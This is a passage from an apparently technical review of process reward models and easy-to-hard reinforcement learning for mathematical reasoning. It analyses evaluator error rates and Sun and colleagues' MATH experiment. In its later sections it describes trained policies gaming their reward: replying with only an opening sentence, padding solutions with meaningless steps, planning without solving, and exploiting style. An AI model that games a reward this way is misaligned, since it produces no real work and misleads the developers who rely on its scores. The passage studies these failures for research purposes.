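Both errors are more common on the olympiad sets than on GSM8K. However, an evaluator can miss the first wrong step and still reject the solution. For example, a PRM that flags step 6 when the first error is in step 4 fails the test, but it would still give the solution a low minimum score. The percentages for missed errors are therefore upper limits on how often each evaluator accepts a wrong solution.

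Longer solutions account for some of the extra rejections, since every step is another chance for a false alarm. Correct solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If false alarms were equally likely at every step, length alone would raise the PRM800K-trained model's rejection rate from 5% to about 8%, and Skywork's from 17% to about 27%. The measured rates are 13% and 68%, so most of Skywork's increase has some other cause.

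### Harder problems and stronger solvers

Tests on harder problems often use solutions from stronger models as well. Zheng and colleagues left four of the less accurate models out of the olympiad sets, and those four had written 96 of the 207 wrong GSM8K solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) studied problem difficulty and solver strength separately. It used 15 language models as both solvers and evaluators, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and a problem's difficulty was measured by its average pass rate across all the models. The evaluators had no answer key, and they wrote out their reasoning before judging each solution correct or incorrect.

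Evaluators rejected correct solutions more often as problems became harder. Gupta and Joshi report that the evaluator wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues trace many of these rejections to evaluators solving the problem themselves, getting it wrong, and marking down solutions that disagree with their answer. In a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems contained such a mistake.

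For most evaluators, how often they accepted wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The exceptions were two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, which more often accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones on harder problems.

The strength of the solver had a much larger effect on how often evaluators accepted wrong solutions. To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

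This suggests that stronger solvers caused part of the rise in missed errors on ProcessBench. The share of wrong solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step also rose, from 3% on GSM8K to 34% on Omni-MATH, and grading by final answer would mark all of these as correct. Zhou and colleagues tested prompted language models but no PRMs, so it is still unclear whether difficulty alone makes a PRM accept more wrong solutions. Easy-to-hard training would combine both factors, because the policy attempts harder problems and, if training works, becomes a stronger solver.

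### Olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators on solutions to harder problems written by stronger solvers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short final answer, and expert annotators marked 1,860 steps in their solutions. On the task of finding the first error, the 72B Qwen PRM scored 37.3, against an average of 78.3 on ProcessBench. Stricter marking may explain part of the drop, because the annotators also marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

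Prompted evaluators mostly erred by accepting wrong steps. From the strongest evaluator to the weakest, the share of wrong steps caught fell almost to zero, while the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one value. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. An open-weight evaluator with 36 billion parameters accepted both.

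Zhou and colleagues found that wrongful rejections increased with difficulty, whereas here most errors are wrongful acceptances. The format of the problems may explain the difference. When a problem has a short answer, an evaluator can solve it and reject any solution with a different answer. It can't check a proof this way, so it will probably accept a flawed proof if it can't find the flaw.

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three frontier models judge solutions with how well they write them. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps accurately than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a weak test, however, because an evaluator that marked every step as correct would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were correct.

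### What each error would do in training

Wrongful rejections deprive the policy of reward for solving hard problems. At a 2% pass rate, rejecting 49% of correct solutions cuts the share of eight-attempt groups that contain a rewarded correct solution from 15% to about 8%. Zhou and colleagues also found that acceptance of correct solutions varied more across hard problems than across easier ones. An evaluator that has settled on a wrong answer to a problem may reject every correct solution to it, so the policy would never be rewarded for solving that problem. Under GRPO, a rejected correct solution can receive a negative advantage if the evaluator accepts another attempt in its group.

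Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives J, the measure of how well an evaluator separates correct from wrong solutions. On mathematics problems with average pass rates between 10% and 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, even for the most capable evaluators. At the resulting J of about 0.3, training would be slower but would still improve the policy. On hard verbal reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, making J negative. Some of those problems have only three possible answers. An evaluator that picks a wrong one rejects every correct solution and accepts the wrong solutions that share its answer. Training on its verdicts would teach the policy to repeat its mistakes.

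Wrongful acceptances put a limit on what selection can achieve. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this for best-of-n sampling with an evaluator that only accepts or rejects. With pass rate p and false-positive rate α, and no wrongful rejections, accuracy for large n approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If the evaluator's only errors are rejecting correct solutions, accuracy still approaches 100%, but this takes more samples. An evaluator that accepts 83% of wrong solutions, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's, could raise a 2% pass rate to at most 2.4%. The theorem covers selection among fixed samples, not policy training.

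PRMs may learn to be lenient from their training data. Agrawal and colleagues count 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K as correct, although only 14.2% of its solutions are correct throughout. They argue that standard training on such unbalanced labels encourages high scores. On PRMBench, a test that inserts errors into correct solutions, one Qwen PRM rated 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones as correct. Labels collected only on easy problems could be even more unbalanced, since models make fewer mistakes on them.

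### What fixed solutions leave out

Scores on these tests predict an evaluator's usefulness imperfectly, even when no policy is training against it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used six PRMs to select answers or guide a search on MATH problems. Skywork's 7B model had only a moderate ProcessBench score, yet it came first in four of six comparisons. Choosing among attempts requires only that the better ones score higher, whereas ProcessBench applies a fixed threshold. GRPO also compares attempts with one another, so a PRM with poor F1 on hard problems might still provide a useful training signal.

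Even a good score is weak evidence that an evaluator is safe to train a policy against, because a test set of this size can miss rare features that make the evaluator accept wrong solutions. Suppose an evaluator accepts any solution containing a certain phrase, and one wrong solution in 10,000 contains it. There is a 93% chance that none of the 759 wrong Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench contain it. A training run with 100,000 wrong attempts would include about ten with the phrase, and the policy would get a reward for each.

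Some effective triggers look nothing like a solution. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Qwen2.5-72B, used as an answer judge, accepted an average of 66.8% of responses that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The same model had the second-highest average on ProcessBench among the prompted open-weight models. Deliberately searching for such inputs helps, but it can miss exploits that training finds. Gupta and Joshi describe a PRM that withstood gradient-based attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit.

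## The experiment that trained on levels 1–3 and tested on levels 4–5

Tests on fixed solutions don't show what happens when a policy trains against a reward model that was trained on easy problems. Sun and colleagues ran that experiment on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. Training used worked solutions and answers for the easy problems, but only the questions for the hard ones. Their best model solved 34.0% of the test problems, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning, and nearly all of that gain came on easy problems.

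### The set-up

Sun and colleagues set aside the standard MATH500 subset of 500 problems for testing and another 500 for validation. This left 11,500 for training, a little over half of them hard. Every reinforcement learning run used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics. They used the 34-billion-parameter version only in the tests without reinforcement learning.

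The experiment used two sources of easy data. One was PRM800K, which has solutions by an early version of GPT-4 and step labels from people. The other combined two datasets: ChatGPT's solutions from MetaMath for the policy, and Math-Shepherd, whose step labels come from automatic completions, for the PRM. In each case, the starting policy was Llemma fine-tuned on the easy solutions, and a PRM was trained separately on the easy step labels.

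In the main PPO run, the policy trained on problems of all levels. The reward came from both the answer check and the PRM on easy problems, but only from the PRM on hard ones. The run lasted 500 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 22 attempts per training problem. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.01 for the PRM800K policy and 0.002 for the MetaMath one.

The other main method was direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes pairs of solutions to the same problem, one marked as better, and raises the probability of that one relative to the other. The PRM's scores help decide which pairs to use. In the iterative version, the policy generates eight new solutions per problem, trains on up to three pairs from them, and repeats this up to five times.

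This experiment is a mild version of the easy-to-hard problem. The MetaMath policy started with 14.9% accuracy on hard test problems, far above the 2% pass rate in the earlier base-rate example. At a 14.9% pass rate, 77% of the approvals from that example's evaluator would be correct, compared with 28% at 2%. The starting policy also failed more than half of the easy problems, so the PRM's training problems were not all easy for it.

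### Choosing among solutions before any training

Sun and colleagues first used their evaluators to choose among a fixed set of solutions. Majority voting, the simplest method without an evaluator, picks the most common final answer. Weighted voting picks the answer whose solutions have the highest total evaluator score. It beat majority voting, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones, although the evaluators were trained only on labels for easy problems.

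In one level 5 example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The robot's speed is 400 metres an hour, so the answer is 10 metres. In 139 attempts the policy mixed up hours and seconds and answered 36, while only 99 attempts gave 10. But the evaluator's scores totalled 11.3 for the answer 36 and 23.7 for the answer 10, so weighted voting chose the right answer. Mixing up units is a common mistake in easy problems too, so one would expect an easy-trained evaluator to transfer well to this kind of error.

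Transfer was best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability. It also did not depend on step labels. On PRM800K, ORMs and PRMs chose solutions about equally well, and a reward model trained on both outcome and step labels did better than either.

Weighted voting also beat best-of-n, although earlier studies had found little difference between the two. Sun and colleagues suggest that their reward model was weaker because it came from a less capable base model and had to judge harder problems. They also suggest that best-of-n may have overoptimized its scores. This is plausible, because a single overrated solution can decide the answer under best-of-n. In the robot problem, one wrong solution with a score of 0.99 could win under best-of-n, but under weighted voting it would add only 0.99 to its answer's total.

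Weighted voting would offer less protection in reinforcement learning. It works when overrated solutions are rare or reach different answers, but a policy can learn during training to produce the same overrated solution often.

Sun and colleagues also tried the approach on APPS, a collection of programming problems. On its competition problems, the 34B model's average test-case score stayed flat between best-of-4 and best-of-16. The flat score fits an evaluator that cannot pick out the better programs among the candidates, which is a limit on selection rather than a collapse.

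### Where the gain came from

The next table gives the MetaMath results as numbers of problems. The published percentages imply that MATH500 contains 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. The third column shows what determined the reward on hard training problems.

| Method | Training problems | Reward on hard problems | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
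| Starting policy | | | 105 (44.1%) | 39 (14.9%) | 28.8% |
| PPO | easy | none | 121 (50.8%) | 40 (15.3%) | 32.2% |
| PPO | all | PRM | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 34.0% |
| PPO | all | true answers | 121 (50.8%) | 35 (13.4%) | 31.2% |
| Iterative DPO | easy | none | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO | all | PRM | 118 (49.6%) | 28 (10.7%) | 29.2% |
| Iterative DPO | all | true answers | 114 (47.9%) | 32 (12.2%) | 29.2% |

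In the main result, the policy trained with PPO using the PRM on hard problems solved 26 more problems than the starting policy, 23 of them easy and three hard. The gain of three hard problems is well within noise, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 70% of the time if the two models' results were independent.

DPO on easy problems alone solved exactly as many problems at both levels as the PPO run, which had practised on thousands of hard problems. The PPO result is still useful, since the model reached 34.0% without any answers to hard problems. That is one point above the previous best result that the paper cites, from a model trained with labels at all levels. But it is weak evidence that scoring solutions to hard problems with a PRM trained on easy ones teaches a policy to solve the hard problems.

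The PPO rows also don't isolate the effect of training on the hard problems. The run on easy problems used only the answer check, while the run on all problems also used the PRM. The second run solved seven more easy problems and two more hard ones, but the PRM also scored the easy problems, so its feedback on those could account for the whole difference.

The PPO run on PRM800K did somewhat better on hard problems, going from 32 solved to 39. PPO on easy problems with the answer check reached 37, so most of the improvement didn't require hard problems in this case either.

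### What happened when DPO added hard problems

The two DPO runs without true answers to hard problems are a cleaner comparison, because they used the same algorithm and PRM, and one added hard problems to the training. Adding them cut the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28, 11 fewer than the starting policy solved. The number of easy problems solved also fell, from 128 to 118, but stayed well above the starting policy's 105.

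Accuracy on the hard problems fell by more than a quarter, but a developer with only easy test problems would have seen accuracy rise from 44.1% to 49.6% and concluded that training had worked. Even a test set covering all levels would have shown a small improvement, from 28.8% to 29.2%, because the gain on easy problems slightly outweighed the loss on hard ones.

The size of the drop is uncertain. If the results were independent, a gap of 11 problems or more between models of equal ability would arise about 15% of the time, and a gap of 14 or more, as between the two DPO runs, about 7% of the time. Both models attempted the same problems, so the real uncertainty depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. Chance would produce a gap of at least 11 about 4% of the time if there were 18 losses and 7 gains, but about 15% of the time if there were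 30 losses and 19 gains. These calculations leave out variation between training runs with different random seeds. To detect a fall from 15% to 11% reliably, an experiment comparing independent results would need about 1,100 hard problems, four times as many as MATH500 contains.

A further difficulty is that two solutions form a DPO pair only if their total scores differ by more than 1.0. A solution's total is its PRM score, which is between 0 and 1, plus 1 if its final answer is correct. Suppose a correct solution to an easy problem has a PRM score of 0.6 and a wrong one has 0.4. Their totals are 1.6 and 0.4, which differ by 1.2, so they form a pair. If the PRM instead gave the correct solution 0.3 and the wrong one 0.8, the totals would differ by only 0.5 and the pair would be dropped.

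The PRM can therefore exclude a pair on an easy problem but can never reverse one, so every easy pair favours a correct answer. On a hard problem without an answer, the rule requires two PRM scores to differ by more than 1.0, which is the largest difference possible. Taken literally, the rule would produce no pairs from hard problems.

Sun and colleagues may have used a smaller gap for hard problems. The PRM's scores alone would then have determined which solution was preferred in each pair, and any wrong solution it overrated could have become the preferred one. Easy-to-hard training risks this failure, and the drop in accuracy would be direct evidence of it. But if they applied the stated rule throughout, both runs trained on the same kind of easy pairs, and the difference of 14 problems reflects variation between runs. The result would then not be evidence of how well the PRM scores solutions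 to hard problems, and it would cast doubt on every smaller difference in the table.

### Why true answers did not help

The PRM's errors cannot fully explain the drop. When Sun and colleagues supplied the true answers to the hard problems, DPO solved 32 of the hard test problems and PPO solved 35, both below the starting 39. DPO's results with and without those answers differed by four problems, too few to attribute to any particular cause.

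The pattern holds for the PRM800K policy, which solved 32 hard problems at the start. The table includes reinforced self-training (ReST), which fine-tunes the policy on its own correct solutions.

| Method | Training problems, all with true answers | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 67 | 32 |
| ReST | hard | 76 | 21 |
| ReST | all | 85 | 23 |
| Iterative DPO | all | 91 | 30 |
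| PPO | hard | 81 | 24 |
| PPO | all | 100 | 28 |

Across both data sources, all seven runs that used true answers to hard problems finished with lower scores on hard test problems than their starting policy. Each drop is small, and the runs share a test set, so the results are not independent. Still, their consistency suggests that training on hard problems did some harm in this set-up, even with a reliable reward.

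Interference between problems may be one cause. *POPE* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with rewards based on the true answers, on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones. The model trained on the mixture improved faster on the hard problems at first but levelled off sooner, and in the end it could solve fewer of them than the model trained on the hard problems alone. The paper attributes this to "ray interference", in which updates favour problems that already earn reward and so hold back progress on the others.

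Interference does not explain all of Sun and colleagues' results, though. One of their PPO runs trained only on hard problems, so easy problems could not interfere, yet the number of hard problems solved fell from 32 to 24 while the number of easy ones rose from 67 to 81. *POPE* also used problems that the starting model almost never solved, whereas Llemma already solved some of MATH's hard problems at the start.

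The updates may instead have favoured a style that suits easy problems better than hard ones. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the PRM800K policy trained with PPO had to find the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before training, the policy explained each step in full sentences and answered 6. Afterwards it wrote very short lines, most beginning with "So", and again answered 6. The correct answer is 864, because each side is 12 inches long.

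Sun and colleagues think this large change in style may explain why PPO improved the PRM800K policy so much, since that policy started out weak. The change may well have helped on easy problems. But short lines also contain less that a PRM could mark as wrong, and each line in the cube solution is correct if the length is in feet. We can't tell from one example whether the policy learned this style because it solves more problems or because it gets high PRM scores.

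Ordinary fine-tuning also changed hard accuracy in unexpected ways. A MetaMath policy fine-tuned on solutions from all levels solved 36 hard problems, compared with 39 for one fine-tuned on easy solutions and 40 for one fine-tuned on hard solutions. For PRM800K, the numbers were 26, 32 and 34. These comparisons used no reward model, yet adding correct solutions from another difficulty level lowered the number of hard problems solved by as many as eight.

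PPO with the PRM solved more hard problems than PPO with true answers in both experiments (42 against 35 for MetaMath, and 39 against 28 for PRM800K). This is the best evidence in the paper for the easy-trained reward. A PRM can distinguish between attempts that all have wrong final answers, and it can favour sound steps in a solution that fails later. However, the runs with true answers used no PRM even on easy problems, so the gain could again come from better feedback on those problems.

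### Checkpoints chosen with labels from every level

Sun and colleagues saved versions of each policy during training and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the 500 validation problems. They drew these problems from all five levels, so roughly 270 were hard, and graded them with the true answers. They used the same accuracy measure to decide when to stop PPO and how many rounds of DPO or ReST to run. This amounts to early stopping with trusted labels, which nobody would have for the hard problems in a real easy-to-hard setting.

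The safeguard mattered at least for ReST, which began to get worse in its third round, so Sun and colleagues used only two rounds. Their tables report each method at its best validation checkpoint, so a run that improved and then collapsed could look like a success. The PPO result of 34.0% therefore shows that a good checkpoint existed and that labelled hard problems helped to find it, but not that a developer could have trained for the full 500 updates without harm.

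Selecting on overall accuracy was still an imperfect safeguard, because it could favour a checkpoint that had gained more easy problems than it had lost hard ones. This happened in the DPO run on all problems. Selecting on the hard validation problems alone would have fit the experiment's aim better, but there were so few of them that the choice would have been noisy.

Detecting overoptimization would also require the PRM's scores on the hard problems during training. Sun and colleagues report accuracy at the chosen checkpoints but not those scores. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats policy quality and feedback fidelity as separate things to evaluate. Sun and colleagues evaluated the policy throughout but the PRM only on solutions from before reinforcement learning.

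On a balanced set of correct and wrong MATH500 solutions written by the 7B policy, the PRM trained on PRM800K classified only 63.5% correctly, which corresponds to a J of 0.27. The ORM classified 71.7% correctly and the combined model 74.4%. The main reinforcement learning runs used plain PRMs, the weakest type on this measure, to keep the two data sources comparable. In a separate DPO test on MetaMath, however, replacing the PRM with an ORM did not improve results. Overall accuracy was 29.2% with the ORM and 30.4% with the PRM in one comparison, and 31.2% and 34.0% in another.

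### Later work

Later research has mostly addressed a different question instead of repeating the experiment. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on tasks that can be drawn as graphs, using only instances with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the larger instances, and GRPO did best. The paper describes this as consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings. This result supports the part of their findings that came from practising on easy problems, such as the DPO run that reached 34.0%. The models never trained on hard instances, so no evaluator had to score any.

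Studies disagree about which difficulty to train on. Kordi and colleagues contrast Sun and colleagues' results with work by Pikus and colleagues (2025), who found that GRPO on the hardest examples beat training on all of them. Kordi and colleagues suspect that human ratings of difficulty cause some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used MATH's own levels, while Pikus and colleagues sorted problems by how well a language model did on them. The two studies may mean different things by "hard", and they also used different models and algorithms. Repeating the easy-to-hard experiment with problems sorted by the policy's pass rate would separate some of these explanations.

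*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, is the closest extension of the reward design. Sean Welleck, a senior author of the 2024 experiment, is also an author of this study. The method first trains a language model to judge solutions, using problems on which a program can check its judgements. This reward model writes out its reasoning and compares several solutions at once. The policy then trains on the reward model's judgements, including on problems whose answers are hard to check.

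"Hard" here means hard to check, not hard to solve. Many of the hard cases have answers that are equations, matrices or piecewise functions, which can be written correctly in many equivalent ways. Rule-based checkers handle these badly. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which a standard checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and human labels matched o3's judgment in 94% of them.

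Aggarwal and colleagues report that their method outperformed training against either conventional reward models or rule-based checkers, both on problems that were easy to check and on problems that were not. This is some evidence that skill at judging can carry over from problems with reliable labels to problems without them. But their reward model also learned from the policy's own solutions, and judges trained on other models' solutions did worse. Sun and colleagues trained their PRMs on existing sets of labelled solutions, not the policy's own, and kept the PRMs fixed while the policy changed. The improvement Aggarwal and colleagues report could therefore come from written reasoning, from better-matched training solutions, or from transfer between kinds of problem. Measuring how much transfer contributes would require a comparison that varies difficulty while holding the other two constant.

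## Reinforcement learning runs scored by process reward models

Sun and colleagues did not report their PRM's scores during training, but other studies tracked both a PRM's scores and true accuracy while a policy trained on those scores. Without some fix, the scores usually kept rising while accuracy stalled or fell. The policies' replies show what earned the high scores.

### Two PRMs as the only reward on AIME problems

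Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that has 30 problems a year. They used GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward. For Skywork's 1.5B PRM, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, the reward was the last step's score. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to find the first wrong step, it was the lowest score of any step.

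With Skywork's PRM, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With Qwen's PRM, reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had stopped attempting the problems and replied only with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

An opening sentence with no solution after it contains no mistakes, so a PRM that looks for mistakes gives it a high score. A weak policy's real attempt at an AIME problem nearly always contains a wrong step, and when the score is the minimum over all steps, one wrong step is enough to lower it. The harder the problem, the more the policy gains by not attempting it. Suppose a flawless solution scores 0.95, a flawed one 0.1 and the opening sentence alone 1.0. At a 90% pass rate, attempts average 0.87, so stopping after the opening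 sentence gains only 0.13. At a 2% pass rate, attempts average 0.12, and stopping gains 0.88.

Once every attempt in a group is the same sentence, GRPO cannot move the policy away from it, because all the scores are equal and every advantage is zero.

### How much of the gain was style

The high scores in the Skywork run could reflect better reasoning that still ended in wrong answers. To check, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not been trained on, and had a language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. If the scores reflected better reasoning, rewording should not lower them.

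The starting policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, which removed 0.169, or 43%, of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to style.

Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores from Skywork's larger 7B PRM by only 0.02 on average. If the 1.5B version behaves similarly, the trained policy had found wording that raised its scores unusually. A developer who tested the PRM only on ordinary solutions would have concluded that style hardly affects its scores.

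The remaining 57% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues call the content component, may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems barely moved. Rewording doesn't change the number of steps, their order or the kinds of claim they make, and a policy can learn to exploit any of these. The 43% is therefore probably a lower limit on the share of the gain that came from exploiting the PRM.

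Song, Song and colleagues (2025) propose in *Causal Reward Adjustment* that a PRM can learn to score style instead of logic if annotators tend to approve steps with certain phrases or a certain length. In their example, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step stating that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number satisfies. They located such stylistic features in the PRM's internal activations and averaged out their effect, which improved accuracy when the PRM chose among solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They did not train a policy against the corrected scores.

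### Why a gradient attack gave no warning

Tiwari and colleagues had also attacked the PRMs directly. They used a PRM's gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed AIME solutions when added to them. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025.

| PRM | Original eight, before | Original eight, with 100 tokens | New eight, before | New eight, with 100 tokens |
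|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The policy trained on the Qwen PRM reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps, even though this PRM had looked like the safest choice of reward because the added tokens lowered its scores. The difference probably arises because the attack could add text to a flawed solution but could not remove the flawed steps, which still set the score under the minimum rule. A policy writes the whole reply, so it can leave those steps out.

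A simpler test came closer to predicting the failure. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and showed the Qwen PRM only the solution, the scores it gave fell by just 0.07 on average. If its scores depend so little on the question, a reply that ignores the question can score well. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial reinforcement learning run before relying on a PRM as a reward.

### Whether these runs count as easy-to-hard training

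Neither run is a clear case of easy-to-hard training, because the developers of the two PRMs don't say how hard the training problems were. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the Qwen PRM's data as about 500,000 problems with known answers, each with six to eight solutions from Qwen's own models, but they don't break the problems down by difficulty. Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, names the models it started from but not the training problems.

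The labelling method probably skewed the Qwen data towards problems its models could already solve. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues marked a step as wrong if none of eight completions from it reached the right answer. They then kept a solution only if a second language model, reading the steps directly, placed the first error at the same step. In one trial this filter removed about 60% of the data. On a problem that the completing model never solves, the completions place the error at step 1. The second model will usually find nothing wrong with an ordinary first step, so the filter usually discards the solution. It would therefore tend to remove the examples that might have taught the PRM to give ordinary first steps a low score on hard problems.

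AIME problems are therefore probably harder than most of the problems the Qwen PRM was trained on, though this is an inference. There is direct evidence that Skywork's 1.5B PRM was weak on AIME problems before any policy was trained against it. Skywork used the PRM to pick one of 64 solutions from each of three solvers for every AIME 2024 problem. Its picks were correct on 3, 5 and 5 of the 30 problems, compared with 4, 5 and 4 for majority voting.

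The policy's weakness is a more serious confound. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solves almost no AIME problems, so any reward had very little correct reasoning to reinforce, and accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect one. Measuring the effect of difficulty would require training the same policy on true answers, and also with the same PRMs on easier problems, but Tiwari and colleagues did neither. Their runs show that a policy can quickly find high-scoring replies that solve nothing, but not how much of this comes from a gap in difficulty between the PRM's training problems and the policy's. The one-sentence reply probably doesn't depend on such a gap, since it contains no mistakes whether the problem is easy or hard.

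### Repeated steps

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards an attempt earns, so if a PRM's step scores are mostly positive, a policy can raise its total by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented this exploit in an early study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, and each solution earned the sum of its step scores, plus 5 points if the final answer was right.

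When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored 0.96 and 0.93 although it did neither. Later steps were a single word or symbol and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total score was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and the answer adds at most 5, so the solution had more than 140 steps. At 0.12 each, 42 meaningless steps add more to the score than a correct answer does, so rewarding correct answers did not prevent the exploit.

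*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same exploit with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a problem about how many residents of a town own all four items on a list, the policy set the problem up correctly, then repeated a line about the values of an unrelated function until the reply ended.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two rules to keep the total bounded. The Clip rule subtracts a threshold η from each step's score s and caps the result at zero:

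reward = min(s − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.96 earns 0 and one that scores 0.12 earns −0.78, so extra steps can never add to the total. The Delta rule pays each step the difference between its score and the next one's:

reward for step k = s_k − s_(k+1)

The second-to-last step's reward is its own score, and the last step's reward is zero. Starting from any step before the last, the rewards add up to that step's own score, however many steps follow, because the later scores cancel. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step and dividing the total by length are more familiar remedies, but they worked less well. In tests on artificially padded solutions, each still sometimes ranked the padded version above the correct one.

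Neither new rule rewards the policy for finishing the problem. Under Clip, the best possible total is zero, which an empty reply earns. Under Delta, two harmless sentences earn nearly the maximum. Gao, Xu and colleagues always combined these rules with a reward for correct answers, so an empty reply no longer earned the highest possible total. Easy-to-hard training has no such reward on its hard problems, so their results don't show that the rules would work there.

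### Plans without solutions

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found three further exploits. Their runs came closer to the easy-to-hard setting because some used no true answers. They trained a 7B PRM on PRM800K, and trained three Qwen policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems from levels 3 to 5. PRM800K's problems also come from MATH, so the exploits do not require a jump in difficulty.

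When step scores were summed, the policy learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings, advising which identities to use, but never put in a number. The table shows how summing produces this behaviour, using an attempt from the training data. The first three steps are planning, and the other six are a solution that contains errors. This PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. For simplicity, the advantages leave out the baseline and the KL penalty.

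| Step | PRM score | Advantage with a sum | Advantage with the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
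| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, a step's advantage is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps' positive scores outweigh the errors that follow, so the update makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Even step 4, which the PRM scored at 0.90, becomes less likely.

Under the minimum rule of Cheng and colleagues, the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, they approximate the rule by reweighting each score r_i before adding up as usual:

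r_i\* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and as the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. The table uses T = 1, which approximates this limit loosely, while the training runs used T = 0.1. All nine advantages become negative, and the advantage drops most at step 5, the first step that the PRM marked down.

Both runs that used a sum collapsed at training step 25, although one of them also had true answers for a tenth of the problems. The runs that used the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

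### One very long step

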